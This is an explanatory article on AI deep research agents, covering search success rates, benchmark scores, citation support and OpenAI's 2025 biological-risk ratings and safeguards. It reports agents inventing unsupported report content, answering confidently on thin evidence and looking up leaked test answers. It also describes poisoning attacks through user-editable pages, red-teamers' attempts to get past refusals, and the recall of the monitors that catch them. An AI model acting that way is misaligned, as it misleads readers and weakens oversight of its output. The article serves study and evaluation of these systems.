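| 10 | 50 | 89% | 57% |
| 20 | 100 | 99% | 94% |
| 30 | 150 | 99.9% | 99% |

A person who gives up after five tries at each fact will usually find most of the facts, but will find all of them only about one time in seven. If a question needs every fact, such as whether two test results are comparable, finding most of them may be no use. Going from 25 queries to 150 takes a person a tedious day or two, but an agent can do it for some added computing cost.

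The available evidence is consistent with this account, although none of it tests the formula directly. OpenAI reported that its agent passed more internal expert-level tasks when it could make more tool calls. In Anthropic's analysis of a test of finding obscure facts, the number of tokens used explained 80% of the variation in performance. Yu and colleagues compared two models with the same search and fetch tools. On one set of 100 tasks, GPT-5-mini stopped too early 75 times and got 41 answers right. MiroThinker-30B, an open model that took about 44 steps per task, stopped too early once and got 73 right.

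DR Tulu, however, did well with at most ten tool calls per question. Its searches return ten snippets at a time, some from scientific papers, so one call can turn up several facts. A better search tool raises p, which can save many queries.

The formula assumes that every query is an independent try, which is too optimistic for real agents. Yu and colleagues often saw agents repeat a query, or change only a word or two, after it had failed. If thirty queries are ten different ones issued three times each, the chance of finding all five facts is still 57%. Rewording a query doesn't help much if the search engine returns the same pages. Agents working in parallel have the same problem when their instructions overlap.

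The formula also treats the facts as independent of each other, which can make it too pessimistic, because one good review article might contain all five. If each query has a 20% chance of finding that article, ten queries give an 89% chance of finding all five facts.

Facts also differ in how hard they are to find. Suppose that each query has a 0.24 probability of finding its fact for four of the five facts and 0.04 for the last, so that the average is still 0.2. After thirty queries for each fact, the chance of having all five is about 70% instead of 99%, almost entirely because of the one difficult fact. Agents also sometimes overlook evidence that they have already retrieved, so the p in the formula has to cover noticing the fact as well as finding the page.

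If no page contains one of the five facts, the agent has no chance of finding all five, however many queries it makes. Continuing to search can even do harm. Anthropic's early agents searched endlessly for sources that did not exist, and some agents studied by Yu and colleagues filled gaps in their reports with claims that their evidence did not support. Many facts are missing from the fatigue literature. Only 40% of the papers that Zhang and Xu examined named the testing standard used. For the others, the engineer would have to write to the laboratory or print and test samples herself.

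## How complete and how accurate are the reports?

An agent that searches persistently can find an obscure fact and still miss half the important papers, or cite a page that doesn't support its claim. Researchers mostly test fact-finding and report writing separately. Fact-finding tests use questions with one short answer, and scores on them have risen very quickly. Agents do much worse on tests of whole reports, which need a judge, usually another language model. Most of the numbers come from developers or preprints, and Yu (2026), in *Deep Research of Deep Research*, warns that most publications on the subject have not been rigorously peer reviewed.

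### Finding a single fact

The usual test of how well agents find information is BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that OpenAI released in 2025. InfoQ's *OpenAI Launches BrowseComp to Benchmark AI Agents' Web Search and Deep Research* (2025) describes how people wrote each question by starting from a fact and adding conditions that made it hard to find. An invented example might ask for the title of a master's thesis about lichens on gravestones, whose author later became mayor of a small town and whose supervisor once won a regional chess title. Anyone who had the thesis could confirm these details fairly quickly, but it would be hard to find because search engines don't list mayors by thesis topic.

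The writers also had to show that each question was hard. GPT-4o, o1 and an early version of deep research all had to fail on it, and the answer could not appear on the first page of results for any of five Google searches. According to *LakeQA* (2026), the writers added further conditions to a question if another person found the answer within ten minutes.

People do badly on these questions. In a trial reported in *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), annotators solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions using only web search, and they had to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up. *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a similar test in Korean, gave four native speakers 30 minutes for each of 60 questions. They had no answer for 44, so they got at most 16 right, while GPT-5.5 got 26 right. A librarian or a specialist might do better, and the Korean trial did not measure what people could do with unlimited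 time or specialised tools.

OpenAI's deep research solved about half of the problems in BrowseComp when the test came out. The later scores below come from Steel's leaderboard, which lists 104 systems and relies mostly on developers' own figures.

| Reported | System | BrowseComp score |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, at the test's launch | OpenAI deep research | about 50% |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 77.9% |
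| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.9% |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5, several agents | 93.3% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, four agents | 92.2% |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3, open weights | 91.2% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, one agent | 91.5% |
| September 2026 | AREX-2, open weights, 27 billion parameters | 84.0% |

OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, also lists 90.8% for Claude Opus 5 and 90.4% for a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent. The order of the leaders means little, because with 1,266 questions, a score near 91% has a 95% margin of error of about 1.6 percentage points either way from sampling alone. The rise from 50%, however, is far too large to be due to chance.

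The last row of the table may matter most for access. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence made AREX-2 from a small Qwen model and released it for anyone to download. Its score, again the developer's own figure, is 14 points higher than the one Huawei reported for SearchArt, which has the same number of parameters, and well above the best commercial agent's score in early 2025.

Outside testing gives some support for the large models' scores. OpenRouter, which sells access to models, ran Claude Opus 5 with several search services in August 2026. The best combination scored 89.0%, with a 95% range from 86.2% to 91.3%, so Anthropic's figure of 90.8% looks about right.

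The set-up affects the score a lot, however. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 scored 78.6% when the software around it discarded old material from a full context window, but 69.0% with a simpler method of condensing it. Claude Opus 5 scored 90.8% with a budget of ten million tokens, about the length of a thousand technical papers. An ordinary subscriber's report may get a small fraction of that. The published scores therefore reflect generous resources, and the same model may do worse in a consumer product.

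A model can also get a BrowseComp question right without doing the search it calls for, by looking up an answer that has leaked onto the web. Anthropic found three more cases of unintended solutions by Claude Opus 4.6, marked them wrong, and lowered its score from 83.97% to 83.73%. In a run with several agents, Anthropic flagged 11 cases and reran them with the leaks blocked, and the agents still got eight right. The leaks that Anthropic detected therefore account for only a fraction of a percentage point of the score.

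A model might also remember the answer from training. *DeepStress* (2026) tested two small versions of GPT-5 without a search tool. They answered between 54% and 69% of the questions in HotpotQA, an older test, but at most 2% of those in BrowseComp-Plus, a test related to BrowseComp. Small models can therefore answer almost no BrowseComp questions from memory, but a high score on HotpotQA is poor evidence that an agent can search.

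Larger models know more, and they may use that knowledge to guess an answer before searching. A model that half remembers a thesis about lichens can guess the title and search only to confirm it. *LiveBrowseComp* addresses this with 335 new questions that are about as hard for people as the old ones (annotators solved 31%) but harder for a model to answer from memory. Guessing first makes no difference to someone who just wants an answer, but relying on guesses would matter a lot for a question about recent or little-known papers, where the model has nothing to guess from.

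In BrowseComp, an agent can also tell when it has found the thesis, because the thesis fits all the conditions. Most research questions, including the engineer's question about printed titanium, don't let an agent confirm its answer this way.

### Covering a whole literature

For that kind of question, a natural measure of completeness is recall:

recall = relevant papers found ÷ all relevant papers

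Zhang and Xu found 459 papers with usable fatigue data on printed alloys. An agent that used 40 of them would have a recall of about 9%. Those 40 might be enough if they covered the main printing methods and surface finishes, but they could also all come from the few laboratories that publish in open journals. Calculating recall requires knowing the full set of relevant papers, which usually means doing the long review that the agent was supposed to replace. Evaluators therefore often use substitutes that take less work.

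Fan, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports*, had a language model score reports from four commercial products for comprehensiveness on a scale from 0 to 4. The average scores were 3.16 for Perplexity, 3.57 for OpenAI, 3.65 for Gemini and 3.80 for Alibaba's Qwen. These scores are high, but the model had no reference report or list of papers that each report should have used. It could detect that a report on printed titanium never mentioned heat treatment, but it had no good way to detect that the report had missed the best study on that subject.

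Scientific work also requires more than coverage. Ai2 (2026), a research institute, runs AstaBench, which has thousands of problems in four categories: finding and understanding the literature, writing code, analysing data and carrying out a whole research project. In the first results, published in August 2025, the best agent was Ai2's own Asta v0, which passes each task to a specialised agent. It scored about 53% overall, which is far from reliable. That score combines all four categories, so it doesn't measure literature review alone, and the newer models in the BrowseComp table were released after these results.

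Kong and colleagues reach a similar view from a much wider range of evidence. They find that AI does best on structured tasks that rely on retrieved sources and have checkable results, and much worse on tasks that need unstated background knowledge or scientific judgement. Literature review involves both kinds of task. It is easy to check whether a paper exists and reports a fatigue test, but deciding whether its samples resemble the engineer's bracket closely enough to rely on takes judgement, and an AI can get that wrong even if its search was perfect.

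### Do the sources support the claims?

Fan and colleagues also checked citations. They ran 100 questions through each product and extracted every claim with its cited source. A language model then judged whether the source supported the claim fully (a score of 1), partly (0) or not at all (−1).

They report the share of full support and the average score. Because partial support counts as zero, the average equals the share with full support minus the share with none. For OpenAI, full support was 71% and the average was 0.49, so about 22% of the pairs had no support and the remaining 7% had partial support. The same subtraction gives the last two columns for the other products:

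| Product, 2025 | Claim–source pairs per report | Full support | Partial support | No support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 109 | 71% | 7% | 22% |
| Qwen | 117 | 69% | 17% | 14% |
| Perplexity | 25 | 56% | 30% | 14% |
| Gemini | 78 | 55% | 36% | 9% |

OpenAI had the highest share of sources that fully supported the claim and also the highest share that didn't support it at all. Gemini's sources were rarely irrelevant, but over a third of them supported only part of the claim. Which problem is worse depends on the reader. Someone who opens the link will quickly spot an irrelevant source, but may more easily accept one that reports the right number for a different heat treatment.

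These figures are uncertain, and the quality ranking, which Qwen led, deserves little weight. Three human experts scored 120 reports, and the researchers adjusted the judge's instructions until its scores came close to theirs. All 120 reports came from Qwen, so the judge may score the other products' reports less accurately. Several of the researchers also work at Alibaba, which makes Qwen. On the quality scales, the judge and the experts still differed by 0.72 points on average, more than the 0.61-point gap between the best and worst products for overall quality. The judge's citation scores were closer to the experts', with an average difference of 0.29 on a scale two points wide.

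The method may also be too strict in places. For example, if a sentence cites two papers, each for half of its claim, the judge tests the whole sentence against each paper separately and may find only partial support both times. The test also measures support rather than truth, so an unsupported sentence may still be correct, and a well-supported one may repeat an error in its source.

The products have changed since then, so current reports may have better citations. BrowseComp scores don't measure citation quality, because the answers are a few words long and are graded only on whether they are correct.

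Yu and colleagues provide newer evidence from two open agents, Open Deep Research running on GPT-5 and Step Deep Research running on Step-3.5-Flash. They used DeepResearch Bench, a set of open-ended research requests whose main quality measure compares each report with a reference report. They then used GPT-5 to check the record of each run for unsupported content, mishandled conflicts between sources, and drift from the question. The check found none of these failures in 44 of 100 runs by Open Deep Research and 13 of 100 by Step Deep Research.

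The two agents scored 0.536 and 0.480 on the main quality measure, a surprisingly small difference given how far apart their error rates were. GPT-5 may have widened the gap in error rates by grading the agent that also ran on GPT-5 more leniently. Still, the comparison suggests that a report's quality score can fall only slightly even when its evidence is much worse.

### What goes wrong

Some errors arise because the agent never finds a relevant source. On 100 BrowseComp tasks, Yu and colleagues recorded poorly aimed queries in 47 of MiroThinker's runs and 41 of GPT-5-mini's. In 12 runs, MiroThinker also overlooked useful evidence it had already retrieved, which has the same effect on the report as not finding it. The two models answered 17% and 15% of the questions correctly, so the best current models must avoid most such failures on this test, though not necessarily when they write a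 review.

Agents can find other sources but cannot open them. When a website blocked MiroThinker, the agent could often recover by searching elsewhere. A paywall is harder to work around when the only copy of a table is behind it. None of the tests above counts the papers that an agent found but could not open, so the size of this problem is unclear. BrowseComp is especially unlikely to reveal it, because its writers could hardly expect an agent to find an answer it couldn't read.

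Paywalls can also distort a report that looks complete. An agent may cite a fatigue strength from a study's free abstract when the load ratio needed to interpret it appears only in the full paper. Studies in open journals will tend to get more space than equally good ones in closed journals. A reader with a university login could fix this by downloading the missing papers, but would first have to know which ones they are.

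Unsupported claims were the main failure of Step Deep Research. In 80 of its 100 runs, the report contained content that the retrieved sources did not support. Open Deep Research had this problem in 25. Yu and colleagues attribute the problem to the demands of the report's structure. If the outline has a section on heat treatment and the agent has found nothing useful on the subject, the model can still write the section from what it learned in training. Leaving the section empty would be more honest but would make the report look worse.

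Conflicting sources caused problems in 10 runs by Open Deep Research and 23 by Step Deep Research. The agents tended to rely on the first or most prominent source they found, without checking it against the others. In 18 of Step Deep Research's 23 cases, the report also contained unsupported content. These counts could well be too low, because some conflicts are harder for a judge to spot than an open disagreement between two papers about whether heat treatment helps. When two strengths are measured at different load ratios, like the 600 and 400 megapascals in the titanium example, the conflict appears only after a calculation that the agent didn't do.

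Open Deep Research more often strayed from the question, which happened in 51 runs. As the agent gathered more text, it followed the user's original conditions less closely. For example, a report could describe rough printed surfaces accurately, with every citation correct, even though the engineer who requested it had said she would machine hers smooth.

An agent can also present an answer with more confidence than its evidence allows. In 38 of 100 tasks on a Chinese version of BrowseComp, GPT-5-mini stopped before it had enough evidence but answered anyway. When the Korean volunteers ran out of time, they left 44 questions blank, so readers would know to look elsewhere for those answers. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra makes fewer misleading claims about its own capabilities than GPT-5.6 Sol, but that doesn't show that it is more honest about how thin a literature is.

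Finally, some of the sources an agent reads are unreliable. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, counted how often agents used pages that the public can edit or comment on, such as Wikipedia articles and Reddit threads. Across 176 questions, such pages made up 17% to 23% of the URLs that three open agents retrieved, and 12.1% of Gemini's citations. Many of these pages are good sources, but they can mislead an AI system even when nobody is trying to fool it. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, once recommended putting glue in pizza sauce because of an old joke on Reddit.

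Deliberate planting is a more serious version of the same problem. The same few public pages came up for many differently worded questions, so a false addition to one page could influence many reports. The researchers simulated this without changing anything on the live web and found that agents often repeated the planted material. Removing all public pages from the results prevented this but made the reports worse, and lightweight automatic checks did not reliably catch the planted material. Many of the questions were about topics such as investments, restaurants and consumer products, where much of the web is advice from strangers. An agent reading metallurgy papers would probably encounter less of that, though a search on a niche technique could easily lead to a hobby forum.

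### Why a fluent report hides its errors

People who don't fully understand a subject often show it in their writing, by using a term slightly wrong or becoming vague where their understanding ends. A language model can write the same confident sentence whether the content came from a paper, a joke or nothing at all. In the study by Fan and colleagues, all four products scored at least 3.33 out of 4 for clarity, but their sources fully supported between 55% and 71% of the claims.

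Citations can make this worse. A numbered link looks the same whether or not the page supports the sentence, and most readers will not click on a hundred of them. Repetition is misleading too. Fan and colleagues note that agents often rely on a few sources and reword the same material in different sections. A reader who sees the same conclusion under three headings may think that three studies agree, when the agent has described one study three times.

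Missing papers are harder to notice than false statements, because a report that omits a crucial study reads as smoothly as one that includes it. This is why systematic reviewers publish their search terms and their reasons for excluding papers. A log of the agent's searches would help in the same way, but only if the reader knew which searches the agent should have run.

According to Kong and colleagues, AI now produces research-like documents faster than it or anyone else can show that they are right. An average report from OpenAI's product contains 109 claim–source pairs. At two minutes each, checking them would take a reader more than three and a half hours, compared with the "tens of minutes" that OpenAI advertised for the research. Some of the work has therefore moved from finding and reading to checking.

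Skipping the checks is risky when a decision depends on several claims all being right, even if most of the report is accurate. Suppose the engineer's design relies on five claims, each with a 71% chance of being fully supported. If those chances are independent, the chance that all five are fully supported is 0.71⁵, or about 18%. At 95% per claim, it is 77%. A 90% chance for all five would require about 98% per claim. Some unsupported claims will happen to be true, so the design may still work.

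An expert can avoid much of this work by checking only what looks wrong or matters most, but a beginner doesn't know enough to do that. Zhang and colleagues cite several studies in which people found language models' output highly convincing even when it contained plain falsehoods. An engineer who has run fatigue tests will look for the load ratio first and notice within seconds that it is missing. Someone who has never heard of a load ratio won't notice, because the table is neat and has a link in every row.

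## How did OpenAI judge the risk in 2025?

A beginner may still learn a lot from a report they can't check, and twice in 2025 OpenAI had to estimate how much. In February it rated deep research a Medium risk for chemical and biological threats. In July it treated ChatGPT agent, which could do the same kind of research and also operate websites, as High risk.

Both judgements followed the company's own rules. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set out how it would track and guard against catastrophic risks from its models. In February 2025 the rules covered four areas: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and a model's ability to act on its own. Each model was rated Low, Medium, High or Critical in each area. OpenAI could release a model only if it was rated Medium or below with safeguards in place, and could continue developing it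 only if it was rated High or below. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders reviewed the test results and decided the ratings.

### February 2025: Medium, but close to High

OpenAI rated deep research as Medium risk in all four areas. For biology, it explained in the system card that the agent could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. A High rating would have required meaningful help to novices. Several tests suggested that OpenAI's models were "on the cusp" of giving that help, and the company expected them to reach that point soon. The distinction matters because help for novices increases the number of people who could attempt to create a biological threat.

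OpenAI tested both the finished agent and a research-only version that lacked the product's safety training. The second version gives a better idea of what the model could do for someone who got past its refusals.

One test required long written answers on five stages of creating a biological threat. OpenAI wrote the questions with Gryphon Scientific, a firm with experience of dangerous biological agents in national security work. A language model marked the answers against detailed rubrics, and a biosecurity expert checked the marking. The version without safety training scored above 20% on every stage. OpenAI noted that the test was reaching saturation, the point at which better models no longer score higher, so the actual scores may have been much higher than 20%. The safety-trained version refused to answer and scored 0% on all the physical steps.

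The version that scored above 20% had no web access, so its answers came from what it had learned in training. Some of the compiling had therefore happened during training, and blocking the model's searches on dangerous subjects would not remove that knowledge.

The 0% also depended on the agent continuing to refuse when attacked. On a public set of common attacks, the finished agent avoided unsafe answers 93% of the time, compared with 89% for GPT-4o and 99% for o1.

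The other biology tests used shorter questions:

| Test | Deep research | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments (350 questions) | 62% without safety training, 55% with it | human average 40% |
| Correcting errors in laboratory protocols (108 questions) | 28% with browsing, 27% without | median expert 42% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 68% and 72% | 80th-percentile expert 63%, expert consensus 80% |
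| Hazardous knowledge in biology (1,520 questions) | 90% with browsing, 87% without | o1 86% |

OpenAI's safety training reduced the long-form score to zero but lowered the virology score by only seven points. Scientists often ask why a virology experiment failed, so a model that refused such questions would be useless to them. After the training, the agent stopped answering questions that were plainly about weapons but still answered most of the laboratory questions, and some of those answers could help people seeking weapons as well as scientists.

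The agent did worst at correcting protocols. Each question described a common laboratory procedure with a serious error in it and the bad result that followed, then asked for a fix. The questions had no answer options, so the agent had to work out what was wrong, which is closer to real laboratory work than choosing from a list. Nineteen scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience had a median score of 42% on the same test, and their consensus answers scored 54%.

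OpenAI gives the agent's tacit knowledge scores as 68% and 72% "with and without browsing", which would mean that browsing made the agent worse, but then reports a 4% gain from browsing. The two scores are most likely in the wrong order, since OpenAI saw some gain from browsing on the same test in July. In either order, the agent did better than most individual experts and worse than the experts' consensus.

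That result seems to show that an agent working from documents can get some tacit knowledge, but the test covers only the kind that people can write down. The questions were meant to be obscure to anyone outside the field, and some had answers known only to people who had tried the procedure themselves. Still, someone had to put each answer into words to write the test. The staff at Stepnogorsk probably also lacked tacit knowledge that people can't write down.

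OpenAI also asked specialists from Signature Science, a national security firm, to explore ideas for new biological threats using the version without safety training. They found that o1 had been good at gathering relevant knowledge, but that deep research could also connect separate sources and apply them in a new way. This resembles what Swanson did with fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome. However, the agent could not produce an answer that was both new and technically feasible, and none of the 31 scenarios they analysed reached High or Critical.

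A different group of experts looked at the test results and briefly tried both versions. They concluded that deep research would not fully enable the average novice to create a biological threat. This conclusion was fairly cautious, since a novice might get a lot of help without being "fully enabled".

OpenAI concluded that deep research could not meaningfully help anyone develop nuclear or radiological weapons. The agent scored 74% on 87 difficult multiple-choice questions that an MIT nuclear security specialist wrote. But OpenAI had no access to classified information, so it could not test some steps. It also pointed out that nuclear material is tightly controlled and that enrichment facilities are expensive and hard to hide. The Livermore physicists did not face these obstacles because they only had to produce a design on paper.

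OpenAI also warned that deep research makes it easier to compile scattered facts about a private person, which may reveal little separately but a great deal together. On 55 manually written test requests, a version without safeguards followed the company's rules on personal data 69% of the time, compared with 96% for the released version.

### How much did web access add?

OpenAI ran the same model with and without web access to find out what searching contributed. This browsing comparison seems the obvious way to measure how much a deep research agent helps by compiling sources.

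Contamination can inflate scores on tests such as BrowseComp, because a model may have seen the answers or be able to look them up. Developers used to deal with this by keeping test questions out of the training data. An agent that can search the web during the test could still find the answers, so they must also be kept offline.

OpenAI's clearest example came from capture-the-flag challenges, hacking contests in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. OpenAI used more than 100 public challenges and let the agent attempt each one many times. The table shows the safety-trained version's results. The two middle columns give the share of challenges it solved at least once in 12 attempts, and the last two give its success rate on a single attempt.

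| Level | 12 attempts, no browsing | 12 attempts, browsing | One attempt, browsing | One attempt, browsing, lookups removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High school | 82% | 92% | 62.9% | 59.1% |
| College | 55% | 91% | 56.8% | 39.0% |
| Professional | 47% | 70% | 29.6% | 17.7% |

The agent scored 55% on college-level challenges without browsing and 91% with it, but OpenAI concluded that the gain came mostly from looking up answers. When OpenAI read through the attempts, it found many in which the agent had come across a published solution or an important hint. After it removed those attempts, the success rates with and without browsing differed by less than the margin of error.

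The correction may go slightly too far. The agent might have solved some of the removed challenges without the hint, and those successes disappear along with the others. Even so, the browsing result at college level fell by almost a third, which is too much to ignore. (Looking up an answer spoils a test, but it may serve a person who wants the answer perfectly well.)

Contamination was less of a problem in biology. Gryphon Scientific's tacit-knowledge questions and the virology questions, which came from the non-profit SecureBio, had never been published. OpenAI reported that browsing helped with virology because the agent found useful information, though it did not say by how much. Where it did give a figure for biology, the gain was small:

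- 1 point for correcting protocols
- 2 points on BioLP-Bench, another test of laboratory procedures
- 3 points for hazardous knowledge
- 4 points for tacit knowledge, if the stated gain is right

On the protocol test, one percentage point is about one question out of 108. OpenAI's error bars reflect only how much the model's results vary when it repeats the same questions, not how much they might change with a different 108 questions, so differences this small mean very little.

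The February biology tests show that web access made little difference to a knowledgeable model on exam questions. They are much weaker evidence about whether it reduced the work of compiling a literature. Most of the tests used self-contained questions, which a person might answer from memory or by thinking hard, and none required the agent to do anything like the titanium review, with its many papers and conflicting results. A test of that kind would need a question that the model can't answer from its training and whose answer is scattered across many sources.

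Searching seemed to help a lot with plain facts. Deep research correctly answered 86% of questions about well-known people, compared with 55% for o1 without browsing. Some of deep research's answers that OpenAI had marked wrong were more up to date than the answer key.

### The rules change in April

OpenAI published the second version of its rules, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), on 15 April, between the two decisions. The introduction said that, until then, "our models' own limitations have given us confidence" that they were safe to release. This is an inability argument, which holds that a system is safe because it cannot cause or enable a given harm. OpenAI expected to need a different argument soon, based on safeguards.

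The new rules dropped the Low and Medium levels and kept two capability thresholds. For biology and chemistry, they are roughly as follows:

| Threshold | What the model can do | What OpenAI must do |
|---|---|---|
| High | Give novices meaningful help that enables them to create known threats | Have strong safeguards before release, and strong security |
| Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole process using connected equipment without human intervention | Halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards |

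A novice here is anyone with "a basic relevant technical background". OpenAI compares the help a novice gets from the model with what they would get from unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared. Because this baseline is fixed, small improvements from one model to the next add up. If OpenAI compared each model with the one before it, a long series of small improvements might never cross the threshold, even if the last model was far more helpful than a search engine.

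Under the February rules, OpenAI could release only models rated Medium or below. Version 2 allows it to release a High model if the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. But the earlier rule applied to the model with its safeguards in place, so in principle OpenAI could already have built a very capable model, trained it to refuse dangerous requests, tested it again and released it as Medium.

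OpenAI now calls repeating a capability test on the safeguarded model a flawed way to test the safeguards. A model that scores 0% because it refuses may still answer when someone asks differently. Under Version 2, OpenAI first measures what the model can do when it rarely refuses, then collects separate evidence on whether the safeguards would stop a determined person. That evidence could show that users can't get dangerous help from the model, that monitoring will catch them before they do serious harm, or that only trustworthy people have access.

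That is a more sensible way to think about safeguards, but much depends on what counts as sufficient. An outside commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found the new structure clearer but objected that the sections on safeguards don't specify the level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI defines the harm it wants to prevent as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it doesn't say how low the probability of such harm must be.

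The Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but OpenAI's leadership decides, and the board can reverse the decision. Another clause lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. To use it, OpenAI must find that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

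OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological threats to a list of areas for further research, partly because it can't study nuclear weapons properly without classified information. It also removed persuasion from the framework. The biological threshold mattered most for research agents in 2025.

The framework stayed in use after that. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* identified Astra as the company's first model to reach the Critical threshold, which it did in cybersecurity. By then OpenAI was rewriting the framework again, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

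### July 2025: High as a precaution

A month before the July decision, OpenAI wrote in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that coming models would probably reach High, although o3 was still below it. The company admitted that its tests relied on assumptions about weapons development that are hard to check. It also argued that it was unacceptable to wait for a biological attack before deciding how strong the safeguards should be.

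On 17 July, OpenAI announced that it would treat ChatGPT agent as High capability in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent met the threshold of being able to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

The test scores alone would not have required the decision. On virology troubleshooting, the agent scored no higher than earlier models, even with web access and without refusal training. It scored highest at correcting protocols, but below the median expert. On tacit knowledge, it again scored above the 80th-percentile expert and below the consensus. On the long-form questions, both ChatGPT agent and o3 with browsing scored above 20% on every stage.

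Contamination had also inflated an earlier result. In its system card for o3, OpenAI had reported that a version that could browse and did not refuse requests scored 43% on the protocol test, slightly above the median expert's 42%. After OpenAI removed more contaminated results, that score fell below the expert median.

OpenAI chose High because its earlier models had already been close to the threshold, and recent improvements that each looked minor could together carry a model across it. Suppose that each new model scores two points more than the last on a test with a margin of error of three points. Comparing any model with the one before it would show no clear improvement, yet after six new models the total gain would be 12 points.

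This argument is sound, but it doesn't show where the threshold lies. If ChatGPT agent reached High through accumulated gains, deep research and o3 could not have been far below that threshold, and millions of people were already using them. OpenAI may have been slightly too cautious in July or not quite cautious enough in February, and the published scores aren't enough to tell which.

The April rules also made it easier to give a cautious rating. In February, a High rating that applied even with safeguards in place would have stopped the release. In July, OpenAI could rate a model High and release it the same day if it was satisfied with the safeguards. Because the ratings had different consequences in the two decisions, the change from Medium to High doesn't measure how much the risk grew. Nor does the difference in rules mean that the February rating was wrong or that OpenAI chose it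 for commercial reasons.

Outside specialists, including SecureBio and seven experts OpenAI invited, also tested the agent and saw a larger change on tasks that required many sources.

OpenAI ran its own small experiment on novices. A contractor recruited people with backgrounds in science or engineering but not biology, and gave each person two one-hour written quizzes about creating biological threats, each on a different subject. They took one quiz with a search engine and other ordinary resources, and the other with ChatGPT agent available. On the first subject, the average score was 50.5% with the agent and 44.7% without. On the second, it was 36.9% with the agent and 37.8% without.

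OpenAI designed the experiment to detect a large effect and concluded that there wasn't one, but a moderate effect is still possible. Given OpenAI's reported margins of error, the true difference on the first subject could be anywhere from a loss of about three points to a gain of about 15. The participants also used an early version of the product with safeguards, which may have blocked the most useful answers. The result is therefore evidence about the product as a whole, but only weak evidence of how much the model could help a novice who got past its refusals.

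### The safeguards that came with High

OpenAI began by working out how someone might misuse the agent. The High threshold concerns novices, but experts OpenAI consulted persuaded it to guard against helping specialists as well. The company expected that anyone trying to cause serious harm would have to keep questioning the model for weeks or months, which would give it many chances to notice them.

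OpenAI then sorted biological content into three groups. The first was help with weapons, which has almost no legitimate use. The second was high-risk dual-use work, such as detailed help with modifying or growing a biological agent, which could lead to a vaccine or a weapon. The third was general explanation, which does not directly enable laboratory work. OpenAI trained the model to refuse everything in the first group and to withhold detailed practical help in the second.

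Because that training sometimes fails, two automatic monitors check everything the user writes, all the agent's calls to outside tools and its final answer. A fast classifier first identifies text about biology. A slower reasoning model then sorts that text into one of the groups and determines whether the user may see it. Checking the tool calls as well is sensible for a research agent, because its searches may reveal what a project is about before the report does.

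OpenAI reports each monitor's recall (the share of relevant content the monitor catches) and precision (the share of its flags that are correct).

| Monitor | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Is this about biology? | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Is this dangerous? (tested on difficult cases) | 83.8% | 64.7% |

The second monitor missed about one in six of the dangerous examples, but OpenAI had chosen hard cases for that test, including attacks that an earlier version had missed. The monitor would presumably catch a larger share of dangerous content in more typical use.

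On difficult prompts from red teamers (people OpenAI asked to attack its safeguards), the model gave a safe response 87.9% of the time without the monitors, so 121 out of 1,000 such prompts would get an unsafe response. If the first monitor passes 96% of these to the second, and the second catches 83.8% of what it receives, together they stop about 80%, leaving roughly 24. The real number could be higher, because this rough calculation assumes that the model and the monitors fail independently, and a prompt that gets past the model may be more likely than average to get past a monitor too.

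The protection can also block legitimate users. About a third of the second monitor's flags in this test were wrong, and OpenAI acknowledged that it had accepted more false alarms to catch more dangerous content. The proportion could be quite different on real traffic, since nearly everyone who asks about biology is harmless. A vaccine researcher who wants a thorough review of the virology literature is among the people most likely to be blocked by mistake.

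In July, OpenAI was still building a trusted access programme for such researchers. Approved organisations in fields such as biodefence and the life sciences would get detailed answers to dual-use questions, but no help with weapons. OpenAI would consider each applicant's biosafety, security and intended use. Part of the problem then becomes judging people rather than questions, and a university laboratory is probably easier to judge than an anonymous subscriber. The system's safety would also depend partly on how well approved organisations protect their access.

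For everyone else, automated systems and human reviewers also look for people who appear to be trying to create a biological threat. OpenAI can ban them, tries to stop them from returning under other accounts, and may inform the police in extreme cases. It tested this process by running two days of red teamers' traffic through it. The system flagged every active red teamer for human review, and the reviewers banned their accounts. This is encouraging, but red teamers attack a system much more intensively than a patient person who asks an occasional question.

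Before the launch, 16 red teamers with relevant PhDs tried to get dangerous material out of the agent. They made 179 submissions, 16 of which exceeded OpenAI's internal limits for biological risk. For each of these, OpenAI either fixed the weakness or decided, after review, that its policy allowed the content. It also set up a process for quickly fixing newly discovered weaknesses and paid selected researchers to look for more.

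OpenAI accepted that some risk remained. It considered, among other cases, a user who spends many sessions gathering individually harmless pieces of information that become harmful when combined. American officials had the same difficulty with collections of unclassified documents, and a monitor that judges one response at a time is poorly suited to it. OpenAI considered the risk low because the novices in its experiment had gained little from the agent. But those novices had an hour for each quiz, while the threat OpenAI describes involves someone who keeps asking for weeks or months.

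## What did outside assessors find?

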